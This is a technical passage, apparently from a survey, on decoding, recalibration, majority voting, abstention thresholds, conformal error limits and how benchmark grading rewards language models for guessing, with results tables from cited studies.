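These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025. The first two columns and the last use MBR decoding, while the third takes the most probable answer after recalibration. In STSB, the model rates how similar two sentences are. In When2Call, it decides whether to call a tool, request more information or decline, and in MAQA, it answers questions with lists.

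| Task and measure | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet, most probable answer | Dirichlet, lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSB, average error | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Helpsteer, one rating, average error | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Helpsteer, two ratings, total error | 2.11 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| MAQA, wrong or missing items | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
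| When2Call, accuracy | 74.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

On STSB, nearly all the improvement came from correcting the probabilities, and taking the loss into account added only 0.03. On the single Helpsteer rating, all the improvement came from taking the loss into account, but the improvement was about as large as the variation between test splits. MBR decoding also helped without recalibration on MAQA, where greedy decoding had an error of 0.64.

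Temperature scaling has no effect on the two accuracies because it never changes the top answer.

### Ten points from option letters

On MMLU, the map reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 11.7%, removing nearly half of the errors. This is surprising because in most multiple-choice exams the answer labelled B changes from question to question, so shifting probability from B to C should do little more than correct a preference for certain letters.

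A preference for certain letters is unlikely to explain nearly half of the errors. Correcting for it changes the model's choice only when another option is already almost as probable as the top one, so all of these errors would have to be cases where a favoured letter won narrowly.

A more likely explanation is that the questions all had the same options. Tomov and colleagues don't say which MMLU questions they used, but their accuracies for Gemma 3 12B all correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 895. One MMLU subject, moral scenarios, appears to have 895 questions. Each describes two actions, and the options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". If these were the questions used, each letter always had the same meaning, and the map could correct a tendency to judge actions too harshly or too leniently.

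This is an inference from the figures. An easy check would be to shuffle the options separately for each question and refit the map. If the gain disappears, it depended on the fixed meaning of the letters. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that recalibration helps on ordinary multiple-choice exams.

### Where voting lowers accuracy

Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return the model's top answer, whether or not that answer is true. With the Australian distribution, a single reply names Canberra, the right answer, 35% of the time. A vote among 20 replies returns Canberra about 12% of the time, and a vote among 64 returns it about 2% of the time. If the answer with probability 0.60 were the right one, voting would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to about 88% with 20 replies and about 98% with 64.

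Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often each case occurs on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using 64 replies per question from each of two small models. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both can be true because the losses are mostly small and some of the gains are large. For example, a model might give the right answer 10% of the time on each of 60 questions and 70% of the time on each of 40 others. If voting changes these rates to 0% and 100%, it lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises the average from 34% to 40%. Someone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart should therefore still use voting.

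The share of questions on which voting lowers accuracy mostly reflects how hard the exam is for the model. Voting lowers accuracy whenever the top answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, even in only one reply out of 64. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so it is not surprising that voting lowered accuracy on 57%. Both models date from 2024, and Llama did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. In Althoubi's more recent tests of Qwen3 models with reasoning, only 13.6% of problems had fewer than half of their replies right, so voting could lower accuracy on at most about that share.

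If we knew in advance on which questions voting would lower accuracy, we could use a single reply for those. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy by 10 to 14 points over a single reply, but that requires knowing the correct answers. A method that doesn't require them is to draw eight replies, accept the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree on it, and otherwise take a vote among 64 replies. This was about as accurate as always using 64 replies (36.8% against 36.9% for Qwen) and needed 37% fewer samples, so it saved compute but didn't avoid the harmful votes.

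It failed because agreement among replies was a poor predictor of whether the majority answer was right. When at least 75% of Qwen's replies agreed, the majority answer was right on 52.5% of the questions. For Llama, it was right on 28.6%, slightly less often than on the questions where Llama's replies agreed least.

The probability of the answer's token doesn't help choose between conflicting replies either. In a typical Qwen reply that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was over 700 million times as probable as the next option. Across different questions, such high certainty was slightly more common in right replies than in wrong ones, but Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong replies to the same question. This may help explain why weighting votes by confidence barely improved on plain voting in Althoubi's tests.

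### When to override the vote

Another way to correct a wrong vote is to look for further evidence and replace the answer if the evidence is strong enough. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers replaced with wrong ones, all divided by the number of questions.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. For each question, they took the majority answer from 16 of a model's replies. They then collected eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on a different answer, trying thresholds of five, six, seven and eight.

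Choosing another of the 16 replies can't correct most voting errors. Voting was right 78.4% of the time, and when it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the replies in only 43% of cases. Correcting the other 57% requires producing a new answer.

More reasoning by the same model rarely did so. Requiring five of eight new replies to agree before changing the vote raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and requiring seven changed no votes. When the first vote was wrong, the new replies usually split between several answers, and in 31% of cases at least five of them repeated the error.

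Having the model write programs that compute the answer worked better. When five of eight programs had to agree, the method corrected 2.8 answers per 100 and made 0.7 correct answers wrong. When six had to agree, it corrected 2.6 and made none wrong. Requiring all eight reduced the gain to 1.7 points, mainly because too few programs produced a usable result. At least five programs repeated a wrong vote in only 11% of cases, so programs seem to share fewer errors with the original replies than new reasoning does. The evidence is limited because the unanimous programs changed the vote on only eight different questions.

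Adding a second model can improve accuracy, but no pairing was reliably better than the stronger model alone. The weakest of the three models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right on 69.6% of the questions. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when eight replies from Qwen3-30B were added and their answer replaced the weaker model's vote whenever five of them agreed. A vote among the same eight Qwen replies was right 84.0% of the time, so the weaker model's 16 replies did not improve accuracy.

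### Why a stable answer doesn't mean the reasoning is finished

Voting requires several complete replies, and each may include thousands of tokens of reasoning. Another method uses less compute because it needs only one reply. The system interrupts the reasoning at regular intervals, asks for the current answer, and stops when the last few answers agree. This resembles voting, but the answers all come from the same chain of reasoning, so they can all repeat an early mistake.

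Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule with two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of competition mathematics problems. They varied how many answers had to agree, how closely, and how often the system asked. They also set three acceptable trade-offs in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy for a saving of at least 10% of the tokens, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points for 30%. No version met any of the three on the problems reserved for choosing a rule. On the training problems, 478 did, so testing only on those would have led to the opposite conclusion.

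One rule stopped the reasoning after 12 matching answers in a row, which saved 32% of the tokens. In about 11% of the cases where it stopped, the model would have ended with a different answer if it had finished reasoning. In 155 of these 216 cases, stopping early gave a wrong answer where the full reasoning would have given the right one. The reverse was true in 16 cases, and both answers were wrong in the other 45. Requiring 30 matching answers reduced the saving to 8%, and 7% of stops were still premature.

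The early answers are often guesses, because the model is asked to answer before it has finished reasoning. Mo and colleagues interrupted the same reasoning at the same point with two differently worded requests for an answer. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time near the end. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the correct one, 46.

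Stopping early can work with a different signal. DEER, a method from 2025, waits for a natural break in the reasoning, has the model write a trial answer, and stops if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. On the same problems, it used 28% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Part of DEER's advantage came from asking for an answer at better moments, but agreement still failed all three standards when Mo and colleagues measured it at those same breaks. They tested only mathematics problems with easily checked answers, so the size of the advantage in other kinds of reasoning is unknown.

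## Deciding when not to answer

Majority voting, greedy decoding and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding always return an answer, even when every candidate is probably wrong. Selective prediction adds the option of declining, which requires a rule for when an answer is worth giving.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns $p-L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. If we call this threshold $t$, the penalty is $L=t/(1-t)$ and the expected score is

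$$p-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-p)=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The model should answer when its chance of being right is at least $t$. At exactly $t$, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Tomov and colleagues show that this rule is MBR decoding with two possible actions, answering and abstaining.

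The rule requires the true chance of being right, but a model can only estimate it. Suppose $t=0.75$ and a model reports 0.8 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. By its estimate, each answer earns $(0.8-0.75)/0.25=0.2$ points on average. In fact, each earns $(0.6-0.75)/0.25=-0.6$ points on average, so the model should have abstained.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.95 on 20 questions, 0.80 on 30, 0.60 on 30 and 0.30 on 20, and gets 19, 24, 18 and 6 of them right. (These figures are invented.) The results depend on where it stops answering:

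| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score per question at $t=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95 only | 20% | 5% | 0.16 |
| Confidence 0.80 or more | 50% | 14% | 0.22 |
| Confidence 0.60 or more | 80% | 24% | 0.04 |
| All | 100% | 33% | −0.32 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. The best score comes from answering only when confidence is 0.80 or more, as the rule predicts. At 80% coverage, 76% of the answers are right, which is still above the 75% threshold, but the score is much lower because the 30 extra answers are right only 60% of the time and lose 18 points in total. The threshold therefore applies to each answer, not to the average of all the answers given.

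The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers had the same distribution of confidence, the risk would be 33% at every level of coverage. GPT-4.1's confidence was almost this uninformative on Ding's science questions, where the model was wrong almost as often at high agreement as overall.

### Whether calibration helps

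Tomov and colleagues call it a common misconception that calibration helps with selective prediction. Their claim doesn't conflict with the example in which inflated confidence lowered the score by 0.6 points per answer, because the two concern different uses of confidence.

Suppose the model in the table reported 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 instead of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The order of the answers would be the same, and so would the risk-coverage curve. A user who wanted the surest half would get the same 50 answers. But a user with a threshold of 0.75 would get all 100 answers and an average score of −0.32 instead of 0.22. An order-preserving recalibration map can't improve the curve, but it lets users pick the right point on the curve by setting a threshold based on the actual penalty for a wrong answer.

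With labelled questions, one could also skip the map, try every cut-off on the reported confidences and keep the one that scores best. This works equally well for a single penalty, but the search has to be repeated whenever the penalty changes.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, provide a real example. They had the open model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions, read its confidence with P(True), and released only the answers above a threshold. Platt scaling left the AUROC at 0.779. But it raised the average score, over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, from −0.075 to 0.024, because coverage fell from 71% to 20%. (They give $1-t$ points for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, which is the scale above multiplied by $1-t$ and leads to the same decisions.)

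Maps that don't preserve the order can improve or worsen the curve. When Tomov and colleagues recalibrated whole distributions, the ranking of answers by expected loss improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

### Models that stop answering after recalibration

Tomov and colleagues also tested answering and abstaining directly, with a threshold of 0.25, so a wrong answer cost a third of a point. The confidence was the share of 20 replies that gave the most common answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and from a checked version of SimpleQA. These are the average scores:

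| Model | SimpleQA: uncorrected | SimpleQA: temperature scaling | SimpleQA: Dirichlet | TriviaQA: uncorrected | TriviaQA: temperature scaling | TriviaQA: Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.19 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.18 | −0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

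On SimpleQA, the first three models abstained on every question after Dirichlet calibration, so they scored exactly 0. Abstaining raised their scores by about 0.2 points, but a user would learn nothing from these models. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the models' agreement predicts correctness so poorly that no level of it justifies an answer, even at this mild penalty. Only the largest model still had some answers worth giving. On TriviaQA, where the models know more, the gains were at most 0.05, about as large as the variation between test splits.

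Temperature scaling made the SimpleQA scores worse. A likely reason is that, with only two options, it moves every probability toward 0.5, above the 0.25 threshold. It can therefore turn an abstention into an answer but never the reverse.

The threshold mattered even after calibration. Tomov and colleagues had the largest model answer only when answering was more probable than abstaining, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, and its SimpleQA score fell from 0.03 to 0.

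### Training the model to abstain or training a selector

Lowering the risk at a given coverage requires better information about which answers are right. Terven and colleagues compared two ways to get it. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to reply with either an answer or "IDK", with the penalty for errors built into the reward. In the second, they left the model's answers unchanged and trained a selector, an adapter that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They trained the selector on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then calibrated its estimates with Platt scaling on 500 more questions.

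The results are averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. Nothing was retrained or recalibrated on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
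| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True), calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector, calibrated | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. At a threshold of 0.85, P(True) released two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, against 0.779 for P(True). Adjusting the P(True) scores with the same 8,000 marks made no difference, so the gain came from what the selector learned about questions and answers.

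The reinforcement learning results are inconclusive. The four versions differed in details such as how many replies the training compared at once, and their ranking changed between training runs. Two versions that were trained on every question at several thresholds still hardly responded to the stated stakes. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered their coverage by only about two percentage points.

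This kind of training can make the penalty $t$ difficult to learn because it compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. An answer earns $1-t$ if right and $-t$ if wrong, so if all eight replies are answers, the $-t$ cancels in the comparison. Training then teaches the model which answers are right but gives it no information about the penalty until one of the replies abstains. Each run was also short, with 504 questions, so a longer or different procedure might work better.

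### When the questions come from another dataset

No method in the table beat always abstaining on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, only 66% of the answers the selector released were right. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, higher than P(True)'s on TriviaQA. This suggests that the calibration transferred worse than the ranking did. If so, refitting the calibration map on some labelled NQ-Open questions might fix much of the problem, but Terven and colleagues didn't test this.

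Some of the shortfall came from grading, because a program marked an answer right only if it matched an accepted wording. A review of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong, 19 of them from NQ-Open. Correcting only the reviewed replies raised the selector's score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering is better or worse than abstaining.

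### Error limits from conformal methods

A threshold on calibrated probabilities works only as well as the calibration. Conformal methods instead set the cut-off from errors on labelled questions, and their guarantee holds however poor the confidence is. To limit wrong answers to a share $\alpha$ of questions, one can proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model $n$ questions with known answers. Give each question a score equal to the model's confidence if its answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right.
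2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let $q$ be the score in position $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Answer a new question only if the confidence is above $q$.

The model gives a wrong answer to a new question only if that question's own score would be above $q$. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. (Ties can only make errors rarer.) Therefore

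$$P(\text{the model gives a wrong answer})\;\le\;1-\frac{k}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

With 199 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 190, so the cut-off is the tenth-highest score. If the tenth most confident error had a confidence of 0.88, the model would answer only when its confidence was above 0.88.

This limit is an average over all questions, including those the model declines. A model that answers 20% of questions and is wrong on 5% of all questions is wrong on a quarter of its answers. Terven and colleagues also distinguish the error rate that conformal abstention controls from selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. The errors may also all fall on one kind of question, such as those about capitals that aren't the country's largest city.

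The guarantee also does not make an uninformative confidence score useful. If a model reports 0.60 for every answer and is wrong more than 5% of the time, the cut-off will almost always be 0.60, and the model will then never answer. This satisfies the limit because a model that never answers makes no errors.

For multiple choice, conformal methods can return a set of options instead. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centric Research*, score each labelled case by 1 minus the probability of the right option and find a cut-off in the same way. The set for a new case contains every option whose score is at or below the cut-off. A system could act when the set has one option and ask a person when it has several. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work that used such sets to decide when a robot needs human help.

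The method was tested on a model with 0.6 billion parameters that makes research decisions, such as which step to take next. The labelled cases came from two research fields and the 500 test cases from another. The sets contained the right option 97.1% of the time and had 1.5 options on average. A second version of the model, which saw the question but not the state of the project, chose the right option in 27.8% of cases, compared with 89.4% for the full version. Its sets contained the right option about as often, but had about 3.6 options on average.

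The proof requires the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they could be swapped without changing the probabilities. A change of research field breaks this condition. The sets still worked, perhaps because a program generated the cases in every field using the same kind of rules. A cut-off fitted on TriviaQA would likewise have no guarantee on NQ-Open.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

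Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0. As with the training reward for correct answers, even a guess that is probably wrong has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training.

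Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. If each correct answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, the model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it would score −44, and the model that abstains would still score 60.

Developers use test scores to choose models, data and training methods. Because the main tests reward guessing, a method that prevents errors by abstaining can appear to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few specialised tests for falsehoods would help unless the main tests change.

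In earlier experiments with three models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues compared training with a reward for right answers alone and training with a reward that also penalised errors according to the stated threshold. When all the models were scored with the penalty, training with it raised the average score by between 0.13 and 0.45 points in all six comparisons. Models trained on the scoring rule of the test should do better on it, but the size of the difference shows how poorly models trained with the ordinary reward can do when errors matter.

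Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because a base model learns how often its training text declines to answer a question, and that rate needn't match the gaps in the model's own knowledge. Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier theorem on calibrated models to questions and to text that contains abstentions.

Their proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The classifier faces an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Roughly, for a calibrated model with many more false statements available than true ones,

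$$\text{falsehood rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}$$

For example, if 20% of true birthdays are missing from the training text and follow no pattern, a classifier that rejects everything unfamiliar misclassifies 10% of the mix. The bound on falsehoods is then about 20%. A model has to learn to abstain when it lacks knowledge, and this has to happen mainly in post-training, where the choice of score matters.

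### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors in existing tests and stating the penalty in each question. A model could then use the penalty to decide when to guess, just as students can when they are told how an exam is marked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later call this an open rubric in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Instead of penalising errors, the instructions can offer credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, the threshold is again 0.75.

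They tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They ran it on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models that were leading in late 2025 but have since been superseded. Each pair of figures shows the average score without and with the method:

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
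|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When models are scored on ordinary accuracy, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants a high ranking would leave it out. With a penalty, the method raises every score whether or not the question states the penalty, so the penalty alone reverses the incentive. Stating the penalty also helps because models can adapt to it. Without the method, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty.

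The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points and would have done better by never answering.

Mainstream benchmarks had barely adopted the idea when the later paper appeared in April 2026. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests from four popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Individual studies do use such scoring. Terven and colleagues, for example, stated the threshold in the prompts for the models that had to decide for themselves whether to abstain.

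Even if tests that state a confidence threshold were widely adopted, they would still differ from ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model would have to judge from context how much an error matters. Scoring replies only as right, wrong or abstaining also gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess Canberra", which may be more useful than an unhedged answer or none.
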